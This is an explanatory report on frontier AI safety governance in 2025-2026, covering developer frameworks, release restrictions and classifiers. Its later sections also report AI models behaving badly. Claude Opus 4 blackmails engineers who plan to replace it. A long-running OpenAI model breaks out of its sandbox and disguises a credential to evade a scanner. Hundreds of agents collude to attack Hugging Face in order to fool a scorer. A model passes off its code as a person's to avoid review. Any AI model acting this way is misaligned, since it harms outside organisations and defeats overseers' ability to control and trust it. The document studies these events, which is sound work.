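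Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) describes the design the company planned for ASL-3 in October 2024. Classifiers would check requests and answers in real time, including answers the model was still writing. A slower system would scan conversations with a model that needs little compute and send suspicious ones to a stronger model. Staff would look for new jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its rules) and respond quickly. Vetted customers could get looser filters if their work required them. All these measures targeted misuse, and Anthropic applied the new filters narrowly, to work on the weapons in question, so they had little effect on people using Opus 4 for unrelated questions.

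The second part of ASL-3 protected the weights. The plans included requiring more than one person to approve access, allowing only trusted software to run on employees' machines, and using decoy weights to expose intruders. When it released Opus 4, Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights. These measures mainly addressed misuse too, because someone who stole the weights could run the model without the classifiers. The limit on outgoing data would also slow a model that tried to copy itself off those computers, but this was not the reason for the decision.

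Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protecting the model's weights against sophisticated insiders. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that weapons misuse depended on large numbers of people having an unprotected model, and that a jailbreak that worked on nearly everything was more likely to lead to this than theft. Few employees could steal the weights in any case. The argument is plausible for that danger, but revising a standard days before having to meet it invites doubt about how binding the standard is.

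Anthropic's tests of Opus 4 had also revealed misaligned behaviour. In invented scenarios where engineers planned to replace it, the model often tried to blackmail one of them. This behaviour did not trigger ASL-3. Anthropic's policy at the time dealt with misalignment mainly through a threshold called AI R&D-4, for models that could automate the work of a junior AI researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to make an affirmative case that identified the risks from misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

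By February 2026, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not yet reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It published a sabotage risk report on the model anyway, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) later made a fuller argument about misalignment, including claims that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe if they were misaligned.

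OpenAI faced a similar choice over ChatGPT agent, which it released on 17 July 2025. The agent could browse websites, run code and carry out tasks such as shopping for a user. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company later described this practice in its Frontier Governance Framework. If it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it treats the model as having done so, even without direct evidence.

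To limit biological misuse, OpenAI trained the agent to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier also checked its conversations for anything related to biology and passed what it found to a reasoning model, which judged whether the answer was permissible. OpenAI could suspend users who kept making dangerous requests, and it paid researchers to look for jailbreaks. It also strengthened security for the model's weights, which makes it harder for thieves to get a copy they could run without the refusals and filters.

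Other safeguards limited the agent's actions. It asked the user to confirm consequential steps such as a purchase, required active supervision on some sensitive sites, and refused certain high-risk tasks, including bank transfers. These measures reduced harm from mistakes and from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions on a web page to take over an agent. The confirmations could help against misuse by outsiders, such as prompt injection, and also against unwanted purchases, which could be a small case of misalignment. The High rating in biology was not the reason for the confirmations.

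Both developers released the models to the public. They accepted that the models might be dangerous and relied on safeguards to block particular uses, so the great majority of customers could benefit. This approach depends heavily on the quality of the filters, because a developer can release a model if it judges them good enough.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. To guard against malicious users, the company monitored use for signs of attacks, sent some suspicious requests to a less capable model and offered fuller access to security professionals who verified their identity. A few days later the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own rules by releasing the model without the required safeguards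 against misalignment.

The dispute concerned one row of OpenAI's table of thresholds. For a High cyber rating, it calls for High-standard safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. Critics argued that OpenAI had declared the model High and therefore had to provide those safeguards. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the wording did not seem ambiguous to him.

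OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended the requirement for models that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. The framework gives some support to this reading. In the neighbouring column, on risks, OpenAI wrote that a model able to get around sandboxes and monitoring "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" could compromise the company's ability to control every other danger.

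The critics have the better reading of the requirement, since the condition appears in the description of the risk and not among the safeguards. OpenAI's account of the requirement's purpose is still believable, because a model that can find software flaws but cannot pursue a goal for long is less able to escape supervision. However, OpenAI had never set a threshold for long-range autonomy, so if the safeguards depended on it, outsiders had no fixed standard for checking the decision. The Midas Project objected that the company could not confidently rule out an ability it had no definitive way to measure.

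Neither reading would necessarily have kept the model from the public, because the disputed words concern large-scale use inside the company. Internal use was a real issue for GPT-5.3-Codex, since OpenAI had reported that its staff used early versions to debug the model's own training and manage its deployment. Although the public debate was about the release, the missing safeguards would have mattered most for what the model could access inside OpenAI.

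OpenAI did not resolve the ambiguity quickly. Constantin reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but it was still applying the April 2025 version in late October (Help Net Security, *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold*, 2026). In that version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it had already announced the first Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

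### When voluntary rules became law

The accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex mattered legally because California's Senate Bill 53 had come into force in January 2026. The law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. Developers can still write vague rules under this law, but they have a new reason to care about precise wording, and perhaps to promise less.

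California's definition of catastrophic risk covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and models that evade the control of their developer or user. It also covers a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. This last category can include misuse as well as loss of control, because a criminal might order an attack and leave a model to carry it out unsupervised. The European Union's code of practice, which developers may use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

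OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to meet both sets of rules, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its own approach. The new framework covers risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, a much lower bar than the Preparedness Framework's thousands of deaths or injuries and hundreds of billions of dollars. It also covers manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from the Preparedness Framework in 2025 because persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm.

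The new document divides loss of control into three tiers. A model at the lowest tier completes complicated tasks but falls short of experts, and deceives people only when testers prompt it heavily. A model at the middle tier performs roughly at an expert's level and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. A model at the highest tier surpasses the best experts at most complex projects, works alone for long periods and is so stealthy that monitoring cannot reliably reveal whether it is evading control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they cover risks related to self-improvement.

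This gives long-range autonomy and deception the place on a scale that they had lacked. But the safeguards remain general. OpenAI promises to apply mitigations appropriate to a model's capability and use, and not to deploy the model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. The cyber tiers repeat the High and Critical definitions almost word for word, but the accompanying description of mitigations omits the specific requirement for misalignment safeguards that caused the dispute in February.

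### Open weights

Most safeguards in these frameworks depend on the developer running the model. Once a company publishes the weights, it loses those safeguards and has to rely mainly on evidence that the model could not cause severe harm even after a skilled user removed its refusals and trained it further.

OpenAI accounted for this in its Preparedness Framework's testing rules. Publishing an existing model's weights counts as a significant change that can require a new assessment, and testers should fine-tune the model if its weights will be public. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained a version of the larger one to perform well on dangerous biological and cyber tasks and found that it still did not reach the framework's High threshold. Such a test is more informative than checking whether the original model refuses, although a future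 user may have better methods or more money than OpenAI's testers.

Once a model reaches a threshold, a developer that publishes weights has fewer options than one that offers the model through an online service. The online service can let a hospital use the model for research and refuse the same help to an anonymous user, while publishing the weights gives both the same model. Meta's 2025 framework therefore called for keeping a High-risk model inside a small research group until the company had reduced the risk.

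## April to June 2026: Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos, then releases it with limits

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Only selected organisations that build or maintain important software could use it, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. Nine weeks later Anthropic released a successor to everyone, with filters that redirect certain requests to a weaker model.

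### What Mythos Preview could do

Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, but its skill at computer security stood out. It could find flaws in software and write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to crash a machine or take it over. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for this. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) attributes the skill to general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy.

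The team at Anthropic put a program and its source code in an isolated container with no internet connection and asked the model to find a security flaw. Many copies of the model worked at once, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Each copy read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report. Another copy then judged whether the flaw was real and important.

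Within weeks the team had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. When two computers exchange data, they number it so that the receiver can report which parts have arrived. OpenBSD checked the end of each reported range but not the start. An attacker could send a start so far from the real numbers that the system's arithmetic overflowed and it treated the same number as both too low and too high, which crashed the machine. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

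Earlier models could find flaws too, but Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting them. When Anthropic tested the models on flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next generation of models states that the test left out Firefox's process sandbox and some other defences, so an exploit that worked there would not be enough to take over an ordinary user's computer. In a broader test on open-source software, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully updated programs, while Opus 4.6 took control of none.

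Using the model this way did not require expertise. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it one evening to find a way to run their own code on a remote machine, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. General release would therefore have let more people carry out serious attacks and increased the damage an expert could do.

Outsiders could check little of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, and publishing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes of its reports, which are short fingerprints that let readers confirm later that the reports already existed and have not changed. Security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases.

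The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, also tested Mythos Preview independently. It reported to Anthropic, for the June system card, that the model had completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done. UK AISI judged that the model could attack a small company network with weak security once inside. The simulated networks had no staff defending them, so the results are weaker evidence of what the model could do against well-defended targets.

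### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic later added about 150 more in over fifteen countries. The terms restricted them to cybersecurity work, such as searching their own systems and open-source software for flaws. Partners would share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days.

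Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage credits for the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) called the arrangement a departure from how developers had previously released proprietary frontier models.

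The purpose was to give defenders a head start before other developers released models with similar abilities. Carlini and colleagues expected such models to favour defenders in the long run. They cited fuzzers, programs that feed software random input to make it crash. Security teams now rely on fuzzers, though some people once feared they would mainly help attackers. In the short term, however, attackers could benefit more if developers released the models carelessly.

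A head start helps only if people use it to repair software. At the launch, maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential flaws. Part of the delay was deliberate. Anthropic had human reviewers check the most serious reports before sending them on, so that maintainers, who are often volunteers, wouldn't get more work than they could handle. Mythos Preview had made finding flaws much faster, but the speed of checking and repairing them still depended largely on people.

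### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview says the company was withholding the model "largely" because of its cybersecurity skills, which could also speed up attacks if everyone had them. The card's account of the decision gives no other reason, though "largely" allows for some. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), written in May, says the model's skill at building exploits was one of Anthropic's primary motivations for the decision. Both explanations concern misuse.

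Biological weapons don't appear to have been a reason for withholding Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic judged that the risk from new chemical or biological weapons would remain low even if it released the model to everyone. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a later Anthropic product page, cites the danger of both cyberattacks and weapons as the reason for limits on models of this class, but that reflects the company's conclusions about Mythos Preview's successors.

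The model's own conduct worried Anthropic. On rare occasions, Mythos Preview took reckless steps to finish a difficult task, including some it clearly had no permission to take. In even rarer cases, earlier versions seemed to conceal what they had done. Anthropic still called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had trained, by essentially every available measure. It rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low, but higher than for its previous models. A more capable model can pose more risk even if it misbehaves less often, because it may do more damage when it does.

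Because of this concern, Anthropic reviewed the alignment of an early version for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely. The review was the company's first of this kind, and was meant to check that the model would not damage internal systems. The version passed, and staff began using it on 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement. Anthropic later traced several of the worrying actions to early internal versions, so the review evidently did not predict everything that would happen in use.

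Anthropic wrote in its separate report on alignment risk that its staff used Mythos Preview heavily for programming, generating data and other tasks. The company often gave the model wider permissions than its predecessors, with less frequent human involvement, according to a passage reproduced in the forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*. Giving the model this freedom would have been strange if Anthropic had withheld it from the public mainly because it could not trust the model's behaviour. Restricting public access addressed misuse but left most of the risk from the model's own behaviour unchanged.

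Anthropic's safety framework also did not require the restriction, as a footnote in the system card states. The framework had no threshold for cyberattacks, so Anthropic could withhold the model and later reverse that decision at its own discretion.

Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos was narrower than some press accounts suggested. The company said that attackers could abuse a particular skill of the model, and that it aimed to offer models of the same class widely once it had better safeguards. Futurism wrote that Anthropic had refused to release Mythos because it was "simply too dangerous", and Tom's Hardware wrote that the company had called it too powerful for the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* described access as limited to a handful of organisations, but more than fifty had access from the start.

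Others compared the decision with OpenAI's choice to hold back GPT-2. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Mythos* that OpenAI had acted out of general precaution, without knowing what GPT-2 might do, whereas Mythos Preview would have given attackers exploits for almost all the world's software. The contrast is fair because Anthropic had working exploits and a list of the programs they affected, though "almost all" is a guess.

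OpenAI also limited two April 2026 releases, GPT-5.4-Cyber for security work and GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research, to users it had vetted. Axios later reported that OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. Both developers tried to prevent misuse by controlling who could use their models. But OpenAI was restricting specialised models, while Anthropic had held back a general-purpose one, so people with no interest in hacking went without it too.

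### One model with two sets of safeguards

In April, Anthropic said it needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs before offering this class of model widely. It judged those safeguards ready on 9 June. Its condition did not depend on how many of the flaws had been repaired.

Anthropic launched two products, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted users. They are the same model, with the same weights, but differ in the classifiers that screen each conversation.

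| User | Requests about cybersecurity | Requests about biology and chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| The public (Fable 5) | The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers most of them |
| Glasswing partners (Mythos 5) | The full model answers | Filters stay on |
| Selected life scientists (planned in June) | Filters stay on | The full model answers |

The cyber filter works in two stages. A probe, which reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. If the probe flags an exchange, a second language model examines it, and the filter uses both results to decide whether to block it. When it blocks an exchange in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 takes over and the user sees a notice. Companies that build Fable 5 into their software get a refusal with a reason, unless they have chosen to pass such requests to another model.

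Suppose a programmer at an online shop asks Fable 5 to redesign the checkout page, then asks for an exploit against the payment server. The full model does the redesign, but Opus 4.8 handles the exploit request. In the Firefox test, Mythos 5 wrote a full exploit in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%, so the switch removes most of this ability while people doing ordinary work keep the stronger model.

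The arrangement depends on the filters detecting misuse. On a benchmark of flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. In its launch post, Anthropic reported that outside researchers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any task, without finding one. UK AISI made progress towards one in a short first test. Anthropic expected its defences to hold for several days against continuous attack by top experts. It also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests.

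These filters also catch harmless work. Anthropic reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but biologists would trigger them far more often. Anthropic had widened its biology filters from a narrow set of questions about weapons to most of biology and chemistry, because Mythos 5 came closer than any earlier model to replacing scarce experts.

The clearest evidence came from an exercise with a beneficial goal. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from a fictional engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Six teams are a small sample, and protecting crops is a different task from making a weapon, but the result supports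 Anthropic's worry that the model could supply knowledge few people have. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 still fell short of its threshold for new weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than before.

The classifiers detect dangerous subjects, so they do little about a model that oversteps its instructions during an ordinary task. During internal use, Mythos 5 still got around restrictions at times, about as often as Mythos Preview had. In one case, several agents sharing computing resources used aggressive tactics against each other to finish their mathematics problems. Anthropic again rated the risk from misalignment as very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview. It also had to consider dangers that did not arise while only a few partners had the model, including that Claude might undermine research at other AI companies or decisions within governments.

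### The hidden limit on AI research

Fable 5 had another safeguard, which Anthropic described in the 319-page system card but did not list in its launch post. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) drew attention to the original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. In it, Anthropic wrote that recent models could accelerate their own development, so it would make Claude less effective on requests aimed at developing frontier language models. Its examples were work on pretraining pipelines (the systems that prepare data and train a model on it), software that spreads training over many machines, and AI chip design.

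Users would not know when this happened. Fable 5 would keep answering, but Anthropic could rewrite the request before it reached the model, steer the model's internal activity as it answered, or apply a small set of retrained weights. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the company's assurance that Claude would otherwise behave almost normally.

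A hidden limit is harder to get around because people can't easily tell which requests trigger it. But it also makes failures harder for other users to diagnose. An engineer who asks for help with a slow training program might receive a plausible plan that fails, and she couldn't tell whether the idea was bad, the model made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic made the answer worse. If the filter had flagged her by accident, she wouldn't know to complain, so Anthropic would hear less about its own errors. During development, early prototypes of the technique also caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning. Anthropic saw signs of distress in those prototypes, but reported that the version it launched did not increase these signs.

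The reaction was quick and hostile. Willison objected to a model that silently corrupted its replies to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. According to Futurism, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that filters were already interfering with its work on running models efficiently. The firm may have run into a different filter, since users were not supposed to notice this one, but part of the problem was that users could not tell which filter had affected them.

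Anthropic gave way within two days. A spokesperson apologised and told Fortune (2026) that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests about frontier model development would now go to Opus 4.8 and users would be told, as with requests about hacking or biology. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop the restriction entirely. WinBuzzer (2026) wrongly said the change was to the rules on distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. Fable 5 had shown users its distillation blocks from the start. Anthropic changed only how it handled requests about frontier model development, which it continued to restrict.

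### Does limiting customers reduce loss of control?

The limit grew out of a concern about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little human help. Five days before the launch, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its own products and systems, according to Tom's Hardware's account of the report. Anthropic warned that full self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control of AI. In a sentence quoted by Scientific American, the company asked for "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, though Futurism described this as a call for a global freeze.

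In the revised system card, Anthropic wrote that it limited customers because it feared accelerating other developers, which might build systems as risky as its own without equally strong safeguards. It was unsure how serious this danger was. Futurism reported that the limit was meant to stop Fable 5 from improving itself, but a customer that used Fable 5 to build a better training system would be improving its own next model.

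The June limit applied only to people outside Anthropic, which went on using the same model for its own research. The system card describes extensive day-to-day use of Mythos 5, including research on how to steer models and work on the pipelines that evaluate them. Anthropic said AI was speeding up its work meaningfully, mostly in engineering, but was far from doubling its overall pace of progress. METR tested an early version and judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The limit was therefore a precaution against a danger that had not fully arrived.

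It could still slow those people down, but probably not by much. In one test, Mythos 5 sped up the training of a small language model by an average of about 70 times, and Opus 4.8 by about 33 times. A customer whose request fell back to Opus 4.8 would therefore lose roughly half the benefit on this narrow task, while someone who turned to the older Opus 4.7 would get a speed-up of about 51 times. The largest rivals also have strong models of their own.

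An example with invented numbers shows how the limit might affect timing. Suppose that a rival, working without AI, would need 24 months to build a model that it could not control. Its own AI tools make its research 20% faster, and Fable 5 would make it 25% faster. The rival would then build the model in 20 months with its own tools or 19.2 months with Fable 5, so the limit delays it by about three and a half weeks. If Anthropic is on the same path, the limit doesn't delay it at all, because its researchers still have the full model.

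Those weeks could matter if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals and uses its lead to improve safety, but neither is certain. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's February argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported this conclusion. That does not mean other developers were safer, but it is a reason not to assume that Anthropic is more careful. A lead also means that Anthropic would reach any dangerous level of ability first.

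Another part of the system card contains a more direct argument for the limit. If a misaligned Claude did important research for another AI company, it could undermine that company's work. Anthropic thought this unlikely, but it can monitor Claude much less well at other companies than in its own offices. It counted the new limit among the things that reduced the risk, since rivals would have less reason to use Fable 5 for such work. This is a sound reason to treat customers differently from staff, because the limit means Claude does fewer sensitive tasks where Anthropic can't see it.

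The limit on customers may have reduced loss-of-control risk a little at other companies, but it has no effect inside Anthropic, which faces the same risk and still needs internal safeguards. The company documented lapses in its internal use of Mythos 5, including an attempt to pass off Claude's code as a person's to avoid a second review. Outside testers found that when they wrote the opening steps of an act of research sabotage, Mythos 5 continued it more often than earlier models had. Anthropic did not consider this actively dangerous, because the model had not taken those first steps itself.

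### The June suspension

Later in June, Anthropic announced that it was suspending customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It apologised and promised to restore access as soon as it could. A later notice on its Mythos page referred to export controls, government rules that restrict who may receive a technology. The US government lifted the controls on Mythos 5, and with its approval Anthropic restored the model to a set of US organisations. The company also announced that both models were available again.

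The short notices do not specify which danger prompted the controls. Export controls restrict who can obtain a model, so they are better suited to preventing misuse than to controlling what a model does on its developer's own computers. The episode also showed that Anthropic did not have final control over access. It had chosen its own partners in April, after discussions with US officials, but in June it needed the government's approval to restore access to Mythos 5, even for US organisations.

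### Commercial motives and private gatekeeping

Critics suspected that Anthropic's limits served its business. They were most suspicious of the new safeguard on AI research, because it helped enforce the company's existing ban on customers using Claude to develop competing models. Will Brown, research lead at the AI start-up Prime Intellect, told Wired it felt as though Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research.

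In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi replied that Anthropic had legitimate reasons for not wanting others to develop frontier models with Fable 5, even if some of those reasons were competitive. thezvi saw hiding the limit as the serious mistake. Anthropic defended the limit by arguing that honest competitors would obey its terms anyway, so the limit mainly affected those most willing to break them.

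By withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave up nine weeks of general sales of its best model, and it offered up to $100 million in free use. Commercial interest would ordinarily have favoured an earlier release. The limit on AI research affected about 0.03% of traffic and hindered potential competitors, so it did Anthropic little harm and may have helped it. Outsiders have more reason to ask for evidence when a safeguard also benefits the company that adopts it, though the benefit doesn't prove that the safety argument was insincere. Some limits were unrelated to misuse or loss of control. For instance, Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans after two weeks because it was unsure that it had enough computing capacity.

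Project Glasswing raised a different objection, that a private company was deciding whom to protect first. Its launch partners were mostly very large American firms. Three of them, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, sell access to Claude through their cloud services, so they were Anthropic's business partners as well as defenders of important software. A small hospital supplier or a foreign electricity company might run software with equally dangerous flaws but be unable to use the model to look for them.

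If a Glasswing partner finds a flaw in Linux and the maintainers repair it, everyone who installs the update benefits, even organisations that never had access to Mythos Preview. This is a reason to begin with the companies and foundations whose code runs on the most machines. Software that only one hospital or power station uses is less likely to benefit, because no partner has much reason to examine it.

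Anthropic acknowledged that it might not be the right body to run such a scheme permanently. In April it suggested that an independent organisation of companies and governments could eventually take over large cybersecurity projects like this one. It also wrote that the United States and its allies should keep a decisive lead in AI, which defenders elsewhere could reasonably read as a sign that the US and its allies would come first. In October Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a larger programme with three levels of access. Any security team could apply, though Anthropic still ran the programme.

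## July and August 2026: OpenAI slows training after its models break into outside systems

Anthropic's limits on Mythos Preview and its successors applied mainly to customers, while the company's own staff kept using the models. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI restricted its own work by pausing employees' access to one model, stopping some tests, suspending part of its training for two weeks and postponing its largest planned training run. It did so mainly because of how its models had behaved, or might behave, inside the company.

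### Failures in limited internal use

On 20 July OpenAI published a report on a model it had trained to work alone for very long periods. Two months earlier the company had announced that this model had disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns distances between points in a plane. OpenAI had given a limited group of staff monitored access to the model, which then behaved in ways the company's tests had not revealed.

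In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's rules called for submissions on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those. Its sandbox blocked outside access, so it spent an hour looking for a flaw, found one and made the submission. Earlier models had stopped trying at the same barrier. Nobody was harmed, and OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method and went on to set several records with it.

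In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted private solutions to the problem it was working on, and it tried to obtain them. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login credential. The model then disguised the credential and wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it did so to get past the scanner.

OpenAI's earlier tests had missed such behaviour partly because they used shorter tasks. Its controls also judged each action separately, and a series of acceptable steps can add up to something nobody would have approved. After incidents like these, the company paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to retain its instructions better over long runs, because its models had tended to lose track of them. It added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and alert the user. The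 user, who has the strongest interest in finishing the work, then decides whether it should continue.

When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI rated the missed ones as low in severity, which is debatable. In one, the model tried without good reason to log in to other employees' computing environments. In another, it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill, and the command failed only because it timed out. The replays also could not reproduce the original situations exactly, so the model may sometimes have behaved better by chance. OpenAI restored limited access and said it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

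### What happened at Hugging Face

Those safeguards did not cover all of OpenAI's internal work. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's production systems. Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible. On 20 July OpenAI published its report on the long-running model and also found evidence that the intruders at Hugging Face were its own agents, which it announced the next day.

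The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit flaws in software. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. A smaller share came from copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling to the public. OpenAI ran both models with reduced safeguards to measure the most they could do.

No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) first wrote that they were "hyperfocused" on ExploitGym and broke in to get the solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research, found a somewhat different motive. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but they believed the scoring program would reject any answer they had obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to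 learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so this effort could not have raised their scores.

The test itself encouraged this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that some may have been impossible. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones the agents discussed with each other. METR counted about 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately but had found an unapproved way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their task, and some refused to take part. One considered whether the attack was authorised, then carried on because another agent had told it to go ahead.

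The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also used accounts on four other services and, on 19 July, gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI said the incident had not affected its customers' data or its products.

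When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards against misuse blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender studying malicious commands from an attacker using them. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, which it ran on its own machines. It advised other defenders to have such a model ready, but did not regard the problem as an argument against safeguards.

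The behaviour was misalignment on a large scale, and no human attacker was involved. Whether it was loss of control is less clear. For days the agents acted outside anyone's direction, but OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any time had its staff understood what was going on. After an alert on 19 July, responders began shutting the tests down within six hours. The more serious failure was in noticing and interpreting the signs:

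- In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Investigators traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that they did not need to stop it.
- In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day.

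OpenAI conceded that some of these signals should have led to an earlier response. Customers of GPT-5.6 Sol were also using the model under stricter controls than OpenAI's own testers were. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the models in this test were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software that surround its public products. It also estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but this estimate may be too favorable because OpenAI had expanded the monitoring after studying this attack. Stricter release rules would not have helped Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage.

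### Anthropic finds three incidents of its own

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cyber tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of a total of three real organisations. The earliest cases dated from April.

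The tests asked Claude to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied the test environment.

| Model | What it did | Its response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
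| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Broke into a company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of data | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
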